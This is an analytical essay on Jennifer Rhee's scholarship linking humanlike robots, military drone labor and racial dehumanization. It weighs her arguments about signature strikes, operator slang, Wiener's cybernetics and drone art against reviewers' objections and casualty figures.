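# Jennifer Rhee on Drones, Military Robotics and Dehumanization in Warfare

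## Rhee's theory of robots and the human

Jennifer Rhee is a scholar of literature and media who studies robots and artificial intelligence in laboratories, novels, films and art. She is an associate professor at Virginia Commonwealth University and directs its master's program in English, according to her faculty page, *Jennifer Rhee*. In her main work, *The Robotic Imaginary* (2018), she argues that people who build or imagine humanlike machines also define who counts as human, and that those they exclude have their work undervalued and, at the extreme, lose their lives. The last of the book's four chapters is about armed drones, the remotely piloted aircraft with which the United States has killed thousands of people in Pakistan, Yemen, Somalia and elsewhere.

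Rhee's next project was a book called "Counting", for which she won a 2019 fellowship from the American Council of Learned Societies. VCU News reported her abstract in *VCU English professor receives prestigious fellowship in support of 'Counting' project* (2019). In it, she traces biometric surveillance and predictive policing back to the nineteenth century, when statistics served eugenics, and asks who does the counting and whom they leave out. She and Caddie Alford, a scholar of rhetoric, also direct the VCU Humanities Research Center's *AI Futures Lab*, a research group on power relations in AI systems.

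### From the humanlike machine to the devalued person

Rhee uses "robotic imaginary" to mean the shared pictures of robots, in laboratories and in culture, that define some people as human and leave others out. It includes both engineers' prototypes and Hollywood androids.

Anyone building a humanlike machine has to decide what a human is. Rhee calls giving a machine human form or traits anthropomorphization, and the Turing test already involves such a decision. In this test, proposed by the mathematician Alan Turing, a machine passes for intelligent if a judge who exchanges written messages with it cannot tell it from a person. The result depends on what the judge expects a human answer to sound like, and *Exploring the Human(ities) through Dehumanizing Robotic Imaginaries*, a review in the journal *Management Learning*, stresses that such expectations carry assumptions about gender and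 race. According to the review, Rhee finds the same pattern across seventy years of robotics, with machines given only what the scientist or the funder already recognizes as human.

In Rhee's account, definitions of the human can leave some people out. Her clearest illustration is the uncanny valley, the theory that robots become repellent when they come very close to human likeness without reaching it. In a public talk in November 2024, which the Wexner Center for the Arts published as *Jennifer Rhee and Katherine Behar in Conversation* (2025), Rhee traced the unease to the viewer rather than to the robot, as is usual. She said it can show that a society's picture of a human has become too narrow. She added that the original theory relied on an imagined encounter with a prosthetic hand, so a normal part of some disabled people's lives was used from the start as an example of the eerie.

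When people fall outside the definition, others find it easier to treat their work as worthless and their deaths as unimportant. This is dehumanization, treating or describing people as less than human, and Rhee holds that it goes together with anthropomorphization. In a 2017 exchange on the mailing list empyre, *Introducing Machine Dreams Contributors*, she told an industrial designer who studied how people humanize objects that her research had ended up showing "how humans dehumanize humans", and that the two might be aspects of the same thing. Leah Horgan, an informatics researcher, connects the two in a review of *The Robotic Imaginary*, writing that machine-makers humanize robots to the detriment of people whose humanity is unfamiliar to the makers.

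Rhee wrote in 2017 that the robot "reflects larger societal practices of dehumanization". This is more careful than claiming that dehumanization starts with robots, which would fail because nobody needed robots to underpay nurses or leave housework unpaid. In Rhee's version, designers inherit a ranking of people and pass it on in their products. Novels, films and laboratory prototypes are reasonable evidence that designers inherit this ranking, but much weaker evidence of how far robots make it worse. The reviewer in *Exploring the Human(ities)* also finds Rhee's history of robotics simplified, perhaps unavoidably, and notes the irony of this in a book that attacks narrow conceptions.

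### From care work to killing

The book is organized by kinds of labor. "Caring" pairs care work with conversational programs, from ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation of a psychotherapist, to assistants such as Siri and Alexa. In a 2020 talk at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, Rhee said that such assistants reflect the low value placed on work historically expected of women and hardly recognized as work, according to *Dehumanization in work, war explained* (2020) in the student newspaper, The Polytechnic.

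"Thinking" turns to housework and to robots that move through physical space. Its central idea is the closed world, a simplified environment kept manageable by excluding whatever does not fit. Rhee discusses Cold War robotics alongside Ira Levin's novel *The Stepford Wives*, in which husbands murder their wives and replace them with obedient robot doubles. For Rhee, the murders show "the extreme erasures that must occur" to build and protect such a world. She is thus already discussing killing two chapters before she turns to drones. Horgan singles out, in Rhee's reading, the complete absence from Stepford of working-class women of color, whose labor supports comfortable households like these.

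In "Feeling", Rhee discusses sociable robots such as Kismet, which was built at MIT to communicate through emotional expression, and challenges the assumption that all humans share one general set of emotional expressions. In *The Laboring of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a review of the book, the sociologist Vincent Mosco explains that US transport security uses systems built on the same assumption to pick out possible terrorists. According to Mosco, these systems are presented as universal but reproduce racial and gender stereotypes. A person whose face does not fit the model therefore becomes a suspect.

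"Dying" is about drone labor, the work of watching, selecting and killing people with remotely piloted aircraft. The announcement of the Rensselaer talk, WGXC's *Jennifer Rhee* (2020), briefly follows the same progression, from AI assistants, vacuum-cleaning robots and emotion recognition to a form of warfare that "requires the racialized dehumanization of drone-strike victims". The word "requires" makes dehumanization a condition of the drone program, whereas a more cautious critic might call it a result or a habit that crews fall into.

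### Why a piloted aircraft counts as a robot

Readers could easily object that drones don't belong in a book about humanlike machines. The Predator, the best-known armed drone of the period, looks nothing like a person, and an engineer could fairly call it a remote-controlled airplane because people fly it.

Rhee includes the military drone among her robots because of labor and history. The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.* and derives from a Czech word for forced labor, and Rhee treats labor as what connects the machines she studies. In 2017 she listed "armed military drones as the labor of racial dehumanization" alongside care, domestic and emotional labor. *The Robotic Imaginary* opens with drones. According to Josh Grant-Young's review, Rhee sets the testimony of Ezzaldeen Tuaiman, who lost his father and older brother to drone warfare and expected to die the same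 way, beside the slang that operators use for people on their screens. She then describes the operators' labor as "embedded in the history of robotics", a history in which, in her view, some people have been counted as human and others excluded.

Rhee's theory still fits drones imperfectly. Nobody gives a Predator a face or a voice, so the part about anthropomorphizing barely applies. The part about deciding who is human does apply. Designers in a robotics laboratory make that decision about a machine, while crews, analysts and commanders in the drone program make it about people on the ground, with much less room to correct a mistake.

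Military funding is a more concrete link between social robots and drones. Rhee wrote in 2017 that her interest in robots began when she met Leonardo, an MIT robot that resembles a cuddly stuffed animal, with an expressive face and small, pink, humanlike hands. She was struck by the ways it evoked the human. Her sense of urgency grew when she researched the Defense Department's funding of American robotics and found that the department had paid for both Leonardo and Predator drones.

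Rhee argues that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has funded much of US robotics and thereby oriented the whole field toward possible military use. She makes this argument most fully in an essay on BigDog, a four-legged machine like a headless animal that Boston Dynamics built with DARPA money. The essay appears in *Machine Dreams Zine*, by Aitken, Berger and colleagues. Shared funding does not, however, prove that a furry robot with a mobile face has the same purpose as a missile.

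Rhee starts with a Boston Dynamics video in which BigDog carries heavy loads over rough ground and a white man kicks it to show that it can recover its footing. Lucy Suchman, a scholar of how people interact with machines, found the video distressing. She thought of how such a machine might terrify people living where the military planned to use it, and she objected to the display of the robot's "slavish subservience". She also wondered what the same engineers might have made under different politics and funding.

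Rhee looks for an answer in existing art. Simon Penny's *Petit Mal* is a two-wheeled robot balanced on a double pendulum. It lurches, steadies itself and sometimes comes too close to visitors. Penny wanted it to be always slightly out of control. Rhee interprets the robot using the philosopher Sara Ahmed's view that people should encounter an object together with the history that brought it to them, including the labor behind it. On this view, a viewer who admires BigDog's balance but sets aside its funding closes off discussion of automated war before it starts.

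BigDog complicates Rhee's theory because its designers modeled it on an animal. Rhee conceded in 2017 that it therefore reveals different things about labor and dehumanization than the humanlike robots she studies, and she asked instead which jobs people choose to automate and what that choice implies about the workers who do those jobs. BigDog also shows that funding a robot doesn't guarantee its use. DARPA paid for a machine suited to carrying soldiers' loads, but the Marines rejected it in 2015 because its motors were too loud for stealth missions.

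### The drone program and Mosco's objections

For most of their history, military drones carried no weapons. Science for the People's *Killing in the Name of Precision* outlines how armed forces used them as decoys, as practice targets for anti-aircraft crews and later for reconnaissance. The United States began firing missiles from them in 2001. *Automated War and Inhuman Vision* (Ganguly, 2024) reports that the use of armed drones worldwide grew by 1,200 percent between 2004 and 2012.

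A strike needs at least two people at the controls. Jevglevskaja and Galliott's study of operators' accounts describes a pilot who flies the aircraft and a sensor operator who handles the cameras, sensors and missiles. The two sit in a ground station, often in the United States, and receive video and send commands by satellite. They may watch a house or a person for hours or days. Once a commander approves the attack, the pilot fires and the sensor operator typically holds a laser on the target until the missile lands.

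Sometimes the crew and its commanders know the name of the person they mean to kill. In a signature strike, they attack someone whose name they don't know because that person's behavior fits a pattern they judge hostile. Mosco, whose review appeared in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, says that this judgment is often wrong. He also describes the "double tap", in which a drone stays overhead after a strike to hit the rescuers, or returns later to attack the funeral. He says these attacks became so common that medical workers typically waited hours before going in and people stopped attending funerals.

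Mosco thinks Rhee's chapter adds little to what readers already knew about drone warfare. He faults her for leaving out double-tap strikes and undercounting civilian deaths. She gives a figure of 1,179, but Mosco, relying on Hugh Gusterson's book on drones, says the number is considerably higher according to the US government's own documents.

The best-known official figures are lower than Rhee's, which weakens Mosco's charge that she undercounts. In July 2016 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence reported that 473 strikes outside areas of active hostilities, from 2009 to the end of 2015, had killed between 64 and 116 noncombatants. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's own count put civilian deaths over the same years at 380 to 801. Rhee's figure is above both ranges and about ten times the top of the official one. Mosco gives no dates or countries for the documents he has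 in mind. His charge might hold if they cover Afghanistan and Iraq, which the 2016 release excluded, but he has not proven it as stated.

His other numbers raise a similar difficulty. Mosco writes that President Obama approved 542 strikes that killed 3,797 people, about seven per strike, away from battlefields where US forces were directly engaged. Micah Zenko of the Council on Foreign Relations published the same totals in January 2017 and estimated that 324 of the dead were civilians. These counts disagree largely because they classify the dead differently. After a signature strike, whoever sorts the dead into combatants and civilians may know little more about them than the crew did, so a low civilian count may be no more reliable than the judgment that led to the attack.

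The complaint that Rhee omits double-tap strikes is fairer. The omission is odd, because the practice would have supported her argument. Her book's first chapter is about care, and those who attack people who have come to dig out the wounded treat an act of care as grounds for suspicion.

The charge that Rhee adds little is true of the chapter as reporting on the war, but it does not address her argument that drone labor belongs to the same history as ELIZA and Kismet. That argument depends on the evidence about robots. Mosco himself concedes that describing the horrors of drone warfare was not really her purpose. He says her subject is how artists and writers responded to it, and he credits her with finding a "remarkably wide range" of installations, exhibitions and creative writing.

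## How people on the ground are made into targets

Rhee's account of drone labor starts with the words operators use for the people they watch. According to Grant-Young's review of *The Robotic Imaginary*, the book opens by quoting "ants", "black blobs on a screen" and "fun-sized terrorists". The Polytechnic reports that in her 2020 talk Rhee also cited "bugsplats", military slang for people killed in a drone strike.

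Harvard Political Review's *In Sight, in Mind* traces the slang "bugsplat" to software that the US Air Force developed before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The software simulated bomb blasts so that commanders could estimate and limit harm to civilians. The Defense Department named it Bugsplat after the shape of the target area on the screen, and troops later used the name for the dead. The magazine is a student publication, so its history of the word needs some caution.

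The phrase about children has a more direct source. The Intercept's *Former Drone Operators Say They Were Horrified by Cruelty of Assassination Program* (2015) covered a press briefing that four former drone operators gave in New York in November 2015. Michael Haas, a former senior airman, said that operators called children "fun-size terrorists" and likened killing them to "cutting the grass before it grows too long". Four people who have turned against a program can show that such talk existed but not how common it was. Because they condemned this language publicly, they are also evidence that an operator can work amid it and still come to see the victims as people.

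These expressions dehumanize in different ways. In *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield*, Lushenko (2025) describes two forms. Animalistic dehumanization likens people to animals and denies them reason and self-control, which arouses contempt or disgust. Mechanistic dehumanization treats people as objects, machines or data, which typically arouses cold indifference. "Ants" and "bugsplat" are animalistic, while "black blobs on a screen" is mechanistic. "Fun-size terrorist" fits neither form well, because it presents the child as human but with an adult's guilt. It may be the most useful of these phrases to someone about to fire, because it supplies a reason to kill, while comparing people to insects only weakens a reason not to kill them.

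Some of this language came from political leaders. *Hellfire from Paradise Ranch*, a book on drone warfare, reports that President George W. Bush spoke after the September 11 attacks of "an international manhunt", and that Donald Rumsfeld, his defense secretary, asked how to organize the Defense Department for manhunts. The philosopher Grégoire Chamayou takes the comparison to hunting literally. In his view, someone who kills without risk of being killed is no longer in combat, and a campaign of such killings is slaughter.

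Rhee contrasts this vocabulary with Ezzaldeen Tuaiman's testimony. Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* records that an alleged US drone strike in Yemen on October 14, 2011 injured Ezzaldeen and killed his father, Saleh, and his brother Jalal. Ezzaldeen was 14, according to a statement by the human rights group Reprieve that World BEYOND War republished. His older brother Meqdad, who worked as a guard for Yemen's US-allied government, told Reprieve that Ezzaldeen, at 20, still ran and hid whenever he heard a drone.

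Calling people ants leaves out details of their lives, such as a brother on the government payroll or six years spent listening for a drone's engine. But the contrast does not establish what the crew that killed Saleh Tuaiman called him, or whether they would have held fire if they had used his name. To connect the slang to the killing, Rhee has to show how contempt enters into the choice of targets, and she turns to prediction and to what a drone's camera can show.

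### Predicting an enemy's next move

Rhee connects drones with cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener founded the field after the Second World War, and it grew out of his attempt to build a device for shooting down bombers. In her talk, Rhee cited his book *The Human Use of Human Beings* when she discussed how drone programs try to predict the behavior of an "enemy other".

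*The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003), an interview with the Harvard historian of science Peter Galison, explains how the device worked. In September 1940, with German aircraft bombing Britain, Wiener offered his services to the head of American war research. An anti-aircraft shell took up to 20 seconds to reach its target, and a plane flying at 100 meters per second covers two kilometers in that time. A gunner who aimed at the plane's current position would therefore miss, and aiming ahead along a straight course would also fail if the pilot swerved.

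Wiener's system learned each pilot's habits during the attack. Radar tracked the plane, and a primitive computer compiled statistics on its movements over the previous several tens of seconds to calculate where it would be when the shell arrived. The computer started with no data for each new plane, and Wiener found that one pilot's data were of little use in predicting another's movements.

Wiener treated the pilot and plane as a single servomechanism, a device that uses feedback to correct its own course, as a self-guided torpedo does. If a plane rocked from side to side every two seconds, his calculation came out the same whether the cause was the pilot's hand, a flaw in the design or the wind.

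The predictor failed as a weapon because it worked only a couple of seconds ahead, and even ten seconds was too far. Officials who saw it still found those few seconds of prediction uncanny, and they led Wiener to think that intention was nothing more than self-correcting movement toward a goal, so an observer could identify it entirely from the outside. In 1950 the philosopher Richard Taylor objected that this definition ruled nothing out, since even a brick that fell off a building and killed a passerby would have a purpose.

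Taylor's objection also applies to drones. An analyst may infer hostile intent from the way a man drives, gathers with others or carries something, but most movements can serve several purposes. *Forensic Aesthetics for Militarized Drone Strikes* (İşcen, 2019), which cites Rhee's chapter page by page, describes signature strikes as preemptive, meaning that they kill people for what they might do later.

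Signature strikes differ from Wiener's device in important ways. Wiener needed to predict only where a bomber would go, because a bomber over London had already shown that it was hostile. In a signature strike, the analyst uses movement to decide whether the person is an enemy at all. The analyst also compares a stranger with a general pattern, whereas Wiener's computer worked from one pilot's own record. Wiener found that one pilot's data did not carry over to another, which should worry anyone who relies on general patterns. The gunner also soon saw whether the forecast was right, but after a strike on a suspected future attacker, nobody can observe what he would have done.

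In Science for the People, the informatics scholar Hamid Ekbia also traces drones to Wiener, but he says he is not claiming that cybernetics led directly to drone warfare. His caution seems right, since Wiener's work is an early and clear example of treating a person as a pattern of motion, which is a looser connection to drones than technical ancestry.

### The German pilot and the Japanese soldier

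The contrast between German and Japanese enemies comes from Galison, and in his account the German pilot was dehumanized too. The Polytechnic's report of Rhee's talk muddles this by saying that Wiener questioned why the United States dehumanized Japanese soldiers but not German ones.

Galison distinguishes three pictures of the enemy among the wartime Allies. Many Americans and Britons saw the Japanese as a subhuman race and called them "lice, ants, or vermin", a phrase Ekbia quotes from Galison's 1994 article. The people of a German city were anonymous when seen from a bomber at thirty thousand feet. The enemy pilot in Wiener's calculations was rational and skilled, but Wiener treated him as part of a machine. In Lushenko's terms, the Allies dehumanized the Japanese as animals and Wiener dehumanized the German pilot as a mechanism.

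Wiener himself distinguished between two devils. The Manichaean devil is a cunning opponent who bluffs and changes his strategy to win. The Augustinian devil is disorder, like a law of nature that scientists have not yet worked out, and does not try to outwit anyone. Neither devil is defined by race. Galison wrote in the same article, in a passage that a reader copied to the annotation site Hypothesis, that Wiener did not see the German pilot as "a racially lesser being".

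According to İşcen, Rhee holds that racial dehumanization is embedded in the history of cybernetics as well as in drone technology and policy. Galison's history supports the view that cybernetics began with a dehumanized enemy, but not that he was dehumanized because of his race. Wiener analyzed the Allied gunner in the same way, as a servomechanism with measurable delays. Because his method treated both sides as machines, it cannot by itself explain why one side's deaths matter less.

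The drone program is better read as combining two of Galison's enemies. Analysts predict behavior from patterns, roughly as Wiener did, but they apply the method to people whom others already rank as inferior, so on this reading the racial ranking comes from outside the mathematics. Operators have also revived the insect names once used for the Japanese. İşcen attributes a similar view to Rhee, that the purpose of drones is to watch people who are "already racially dehumanized".

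### A boy or a man of military age

"Drone omniscience is a fallacy," Rhee said in the same talk. She showed the silhouette of a young male on a bicycle on a dirt road. His life can depend on whether he is judged to be a boy or a man of military age. Rhee stressed that a human makes that judgment, although people rarely think of the operator behind a strike.

In one such case, in 2015, a US drone killed Ezzaldeen Tuaiman's 13-year-old brother, Mohammed. The Intercept (2015) reported that a member of al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch had told The New York Times that Mohammed belonged to the group, though the man did not know Mohammed's age. Airwars found no evidence of militant activity, and a Yemeni victims' organization described him as a normal sixth-grader who had recently been in the hospital after a camel kicked him. These accounts do not settle what Mohammed was doing in the car, but the al-Qaeda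 member is a poor authority on whether Mohammed was a fighter, since he did not know Mohammed was a child.

A viewer could misread Rhee's silhouette because the image is too poor to show the rider's age, or because the viewer misunderstands a clear image. A better camera would help with the first problem. İşcen reports Rhee's argument that operators bring Western expectations to clothing and social customs, and so mistake ordinary behavior for terrorist activity. Higher resolution would not correct that mistake, and hours of additional video might give an observer more behavior to misread.

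The category "military-aged male" makes the second kind of error more likely. The term is common enough in drone operations that Elish (2018) includes it, as MAM, in the list of abbreviations in *24/7*, a dissertation on the Air Force's drone work. In a February 2010 strike in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, drone operators put the Afghan civilians they were watching in this category. Besides giving a man's age and sex, the label implies that he could fight, and a crew looking for fighters can easily assume that he does. İşcen notes that US officials also counted dead men of this age as combatants unless later evidence cleared them.

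Video of a July 2007 helicopter attack in Baghdad, which WikiLeaks published with the crews' radio conversation, shows the whole sequence from image to killing. According to Harvard Political Review, the crews of US Apache helicopters saw a group of men, mistook two Reuters journalists' cameras for weapons, and opened fire. One man remarked on "those dead bastards". When a van drove up and its occupants began loading casualties, the crews took this for an attempt to hide insurgents and their weapons, and fired again. Ground troops reported eleven dead Iraqis and a wounded child. Someone said over the radio that it was "their fault for bringing their kids into a battle".

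At each step someone resolved an ambiguity in favor of attack. The men mistook a camera for a gun and a rescue for concealment. When the child's presence might have cast doubt on the whole interpretation, the speaker kept the word "battle" and blamed the parents. The sequence fits Rhee's account of misreading very well, except that these men were in the air above the people they killed, not operating a drone.

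İşcen gives more weight to the image itself, arguing that aerial views reduce bodies to indistinct shapes and so make dehumanization easier. Some of this evidence concerns satellite images, not a drone's live video. After a strike on Miranshah, Pakistan, in March 2012, the research group Forensic Architecture could not find the missile's entry hole in a satellite image because the hole was smaller than one pixel. That limits outside investigators but is little evidence of what the crew could see. The journalist Mark Bowden, quoted in Harvard Political Review, wrote that a drone operator sees the carnage "close-up, in real time", including severed body parts and grieving relatives.

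If operators see this much and continue, poor vision cannot be the main explanation. In *The Limits of Recognition* (2020), Adelman criticizes opponents of drones for assuming that operators would stop if only they recognized their targets as human. She thinks this assumption underestimates operators by implying that they don't understand what they are doing, and may also overestimate them by presuming a hidden goodness that the right image would bring out.

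This criticism does not undermine Rhee's point about omniscience, which concerns what observers can know, not how kind they would be if they knew more. The point does not establish that drones kill more of the wrong people than other weapons do, and an artillery crew usually sees far less of its target. Still, believing that a drone sees everything is dangerous, because a commander who trusts the picture has less reason to ask what it leaves out.

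### Does remote killing rely on dehumanization or produce it?

Critics of drones often treat two causal claims as one. The first is that remote killing relies on dehumanization, meaning that the people who order, carry out and tolerate the strikes already think less of the victims. The second is that remote killing produces dehumanization, because distance and screens weaken the regard people would otherwise have for the victims. Bringing crews back to the battlefield should help if distance creates the contempt, but would change little if the contempt comes first.

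Rhee mostly argues that drone warfare relies on dehumanization that already exists. The announcement of her talk on WGXC used the word "requires", and İşcen's paraphrase includes the word "already". Horgan's review of *The Robotic Imaginary* suggests an intermediate position when it calls drone labor the most explicit scene of "robot-amplified dehumanization". On this reading, drone warfare would partly rely on existing dehumanization and partly produce more of it. Lushenko also treats dehumanization as both a cause and an effect, though of public support for these weapons and not of the crews' behavior.

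There is little evidence that distance produces dehumanization. The Baghdad recording shows that airmen can talk with contempt about people below them without being an ocean away from them. But the helicopter crews also looked through sights and screens, so the recording cannot show that distance has no effect. A proper test would compare similar crews making similar decisions from nearby and far away.

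Elish raises a related doubt after fourteen months of fieldwork, between 2010 and 2015, among Air Force officers, defense contractors and others involved in drone operations. She argues that much of the war takes place close to home, on bases and in offices in the United States, where it is seen as ordinary work. Many writers say instead that Americans hardly notice their wars because the fighting is so remote. Elish studies what the public notices, so her findings bear only indirectly on what operators feel, but they do suggest that physical distance explains less than many writers claim.

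Experiments on public opinion complicate the racial part of Rhee's argument. Lushenko reports two earlier studies in which he and his co-authors varied the description of a drone strike's target. Changing the target's skin color and location did not raise support for US strikes, and neither did changing sex, gender role and race. In both studies, support was highest in the control group, which was given none of these details. Lushenko infers that people may be more willing to approve a strike when they know less about the person it kills.

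That result favors anonymity over race as an explanation, but it isn't decisive. Respondents who were told nothing about the target may have imagined one, and after two decades of news about strikes on Muslim countries, many probably pictured much the same man. Some respondents may also have hidden a prejudice once the question mentioned skin color. The survey also sampled members of the public, who do not choose targets.

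Lushenko and his colleagues have since run a more direct experiment on a representative sample of Americans, with a parallel survey planned in Israel. They vary whether words or pictures present the target and whether a human operator or a machine decides to attack. Lushenko expects mechanistic dehumanization in images to affect support more than animalistic dehumanization in words. His 2025 article gives no results or sample sizes. The design he describes ties each form of dehumanization to a different medium, so if the pictures have the larger effect, the reason could be that they make people look like objects or just that they are pictures.

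Soldiers called their enemies vermin long before armed drones existed, so a skeptic may question what drones have to do with dehumanization. Colonial bombing is an especially close precedent. Ekbia writes that in January 1920 Britain sent six planes to bomb the followers of Mohammed Abdullah Hassan, who led an uprising in the Horn of Africa, as a cheap way to police the empire. İşcen, drawing on the historian Priya Satia, describes British air control of Iraq in the 1920s as a permanent method of government. The assumption behind the label "military-aged male" is also decades older than the armed drone. F. H. Humphreys, who headed the British administration in Iraq, warned against applying European ideas of a civilian population to a country where "the whole of its male population are potential fighters".

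Rhee anticipates much of this and never says that drones invented racial dehumanization. İşcen reports that she borrows the idea of a "colonial continuum" from the scholar Nishant Upadhyay and criticizes people who see drone strikes as exceptional events overseas. Rhee groups the strikes with racial violence inside Western countries and compares the targeting of suspects abroad with the New York police's stop-and-frisk searches. The older examples therefore support her view that drone strikes are not exceptional.

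It is also harder for Rhee to say what is distinctive about drones if the same contempt guided British bombers and guides American police, because that contempt cannot then explain why a government would choose a drone in particular. Killing from a distance also does not always require racial contempt. The Allies bombed German cities without regarding the inhabitants as a lesser race, and Russia and Ukraine now use drones against each other in a war that does not follow the old colonial divide. The claim that such killing "requires" racial contempt is defensible, at most, for the American program in places such as Yemen and Pakistan.

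Drones add prolonged attention to individuals. Humphreys could call every man in Iraq a potential fighter without looking at any of them. A drone crew may follow one man for days, learn when he leaves home and whom he visits, and still attack without knowing his name. Even when the target's name is known, attacks can kill other people. Reprieve found that US attempts to kill 41 named people had led to the deaths of 1,147 others, about 28 for each named target.

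## What drone art can and cannot show

Rhee devotes much of her chapter to several artists who have tried to change what people far away see of drone strikes. Their projects date from 2011 to 2014, when the US government kept secret most of its strikes outside declared war zones.

### The works in Rhee's chapter

Teju Cole, a Nigerian American writer, published *Seven Short Stories About Drones* on Twitter in January 2013. Each story is a single post that starts with the opening of a well-known novel and cuts it off with a strike. Graae (2019) quotes the first in *The Cruel Drone*, a thesis on how people imagine drone warfare. In it, Virginia Woolf's Mrs. Dalloway says she will buy the flowers herself, and Cole adds, "Pity. A signature strike leveled the florist's." In the second story, Ishmael from *Moby-Dick* calls himself "a young man of military age" and dies at his own wedding.

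According to the reviewer in *Exploring the Human(ities) through Dehumanizing Robotic Imaginaries*, Rhee values the stories for a perplexing effect of knowing and not knowing. Readers of Woolf know what the strike has interrupted, including the party Mrs. Dalloway is giving that evening. They know nothing comparable about the people who died at real weddings in Yemen, and Cole doesn't tell them. The stories can show readers that they mourn a fictional Londoner more easily than a dead Yemeni, but not who the Yemeni was.

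The same reviewer pairs Cole with Omer Fast, whose half-hour film *5,000 Feet Is the Best* (2011) draws on his interviews with a Predator operator. In one episode, a family that looks American drives out of town and is caught in a drone strike. Fast makes a familiar scene strange, and the reviewer finds this technique most powerful where it concerns race.

James Bridle, a British artist and writer, started Dronestagram in 2012. After news of a drone strike, Bridle looked up the location and posted a Google Maps satellite image of it on Instagram with a short account of the attack. In a Japan Times interview, *James Bridle examines war in social media age* (2014), Bridle said that people go to Instagram every day to share pictures of their lives, whereas drone attacks were "invisible acts of war in an age of mass media".

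According to The Polytechnic, Rhee used Dronestagram in her 2020 talk to demonstrate the limits of drone vision, because the sterile image never shows the horror on the ground after a strike. But Bridle's pictures were satellite images, often taken before the attack, so they are good evidence of how little the public could see but much weaker evidence of what the drone crews saw.

In 2012 Essam Attia put up posters in New York that looked like police advertising and showed a police department drone firing a missile at a fleeing family. He also made a mock street sign for an "authorized drone strike zone", in force from 8 am to 8 pm, including Sundays. The police tracked him down and arrested him that year. In The Polytechnic's account, Rhee used his satire to show how normal drone strikes have become in communities of color, which fits her view that strikes abroad and policing at home are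 connected. The satire works because New Yorkers find a missile on their own street absurd, though it would have been a plain description of life in Waziristan, the part of Pakistan that US drones attacked most.

#NotABugSplat was an artwork addressed to drone crews. In April 2014, the artists unrolled a 60-by-90-foot portrait of a girl on a field in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, in northwestern Pakistan. They chose the title in response to "bug splat", military slang for people killed by drones. Noor Behram, a photojournalist from Waziristan who had visited about seventy strike sites to record the damage, took the original picture. It showed the girl with two siblings after a strike on Dande Darpa Khel had killed their parents and their seven-year-old brother.

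According to *The Limits of Recognition*, artists from France, the United States and Pakistan worked on the installation with two human rights organizations, local residents and the advertising agency BBDO Pakistan, which won several Clio awards for it. After about two weeks, local people took the fabric for roofing and other uses, but the makers said the face would remain in satellite images.

### Recognition and its limits

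The makers thought operators would behave differently if they could see a child's face, and one artist told CNN about wanting to shame them. This is an appeal to recognition, in which the viewer sees that the person on the screen is human and then acts differently.

Leah Horgan's review of *The Robotic Imaginary* presents the project in almost the opposite way. In her account of the chapter, #NotABugSplat shows that it is impossible to recognize anyone's humanity from the position of the drone. The portrait's size supports this reading. It covered nearly twice the area of a tennis court because a face of ordinary size would have been too small to see from the air. A crew that noticed it would have recognized a photograph, but any real children near the field would have looked as small as before.

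The two readings also differ on what it would mean if the portrait never led an operator to hold fire. On the first reading, its makers would have failed in their aim, but a critic who thinks the drone's view rules out recognition would take the same result as confirmation. That makes the second reading hard to test, since only an operator holding fire because of the portrait would count against it.

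Horgan adds that an art gallery is no better a place than a drone for recognizing humanity. Josh Grant-Young, in another review of *The Robotic Imaginary*, likewise writes that Rhee pushes readers to question their own ethical position as well as the drone's. A gallery visitor looking at a picture of a bereaved girl also watches from safety and decides whether she deserves concern.

Pong (2022), in *The Art of Drone Warfare*, describes the resulting dilemma for artists. Many want both to show the gap between those who watch and those below and to bridge it. But work that tries to bridge it for the watchers shows the people below only on the watchers' terms. Some artists try to win empathy by imagining drones over Western countries. Pong's examples include Bridle's *Drone Shadows* and Tomas van Houtryve's *Blue Sky Days*, and Attia's posters use the same device.

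According to Pong, Rhee wants readers to confront the limits of "the identificatory relation" between Western and non-Western people. Identification is the thought that the girl could be one's own daughter. The viewer cares about her because she resembles someone they already love, so this concern is likely to fail when there is no such resemblance, for instance with a bearded stranger carrying a rifle in a district where many men carry one. Grant-Young calls Rhee's alternative "dis-identification." Rhee's criticism of identification is convincing, but she asks a lot of an audience. Charities put one child's face on a poster because people respond to it, and a viewer who has learned to distrust that response may do nothing.

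### The human as unknowable and vulnerable

Rhee's alternative is to stop treating knowledge of a person as the condition for protecting them. In the epilogue of *The Robotic Imaginary*, "The Human: That Which We Have Yet to Know", she proposes thinking of the human as "an unimaginably capacious category that refuses dehumanizing exclusions" (quoted in a review in *Management Learning*).

Part of this comes from Édouard Glissant, a philosopher and poet from Martinique, who held that people have a right to opacity, or to remain partly unknown and illegible to others. Blas (2016), in *Opacities*, explains this as an ethical stance against imperial conquest. For Glissant, opacity is a difference between people that nobody can quantify or sort into existing categories, and he wanted everyone to "clamor for the right to opacity".

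A signature strike depends on this kind of sorting. If the analyst accepted Glissant's principle of opacity, his failure to understand a gathering of men would show a limit in his own knowledge and give him no reason to attack them. Their safety would not depend, as it still would under recognition, on whether someone watching from overhead judged them human enough.

Rhee takes the idea of a common bodily vulnerability from the American philosopher Judith Butler. Everyone has a body that other people can injure or care for, and no one survives infancy without care. In an earlier chapter, Rhee finds this idea in the performances of the Australian artist Stelarc. For *Fractal Flesh*, he attached electrodes to his muscles, and people in other cities moved his limbs over a computer network. The *Management Learning* reviewer describes the effect as a shared responsibility for one another's vulnerability.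 The performance uncomfortably resembles a drone strike, in which people also act on a distant body through a screen, but Stelarc had agreed to it.

The two ideas are compatible. Butler's requires knowing at least that a stranger can be hurt, but that is true of every human body, so nobody has to study a particular person to find it out. A harder objection is that vulnerability does not distinguish a bystander from a man about to plant a bomb, and soldiers have always known that their enemies can be hurt. A commander therefore cannot use Rhee's alternative to decide whom he may attack. It works better as a rule for cases of doubt, under which a stranger's unfamiliar behavior never counts as evidence against him.

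### Clothing against the thermal camera

Two years before the book, Rhee published "Adam Harvey's 'Anti-Drone' Wear in Three Sites of Opacity" in the collection that Blas edited for the journal *Camera Obscura*. It is about Stealth Wear, a line of clothing that includes a burqa, a hijab and a hoodie. Harvey writes in *Stealth Wear* that he developed the line in the fall of 2012 and first showed it in London on January 17, 2013. He made the garments to separate people from drones, drawing on the idea in traditional Islamic dress that a garment can separate man from God.

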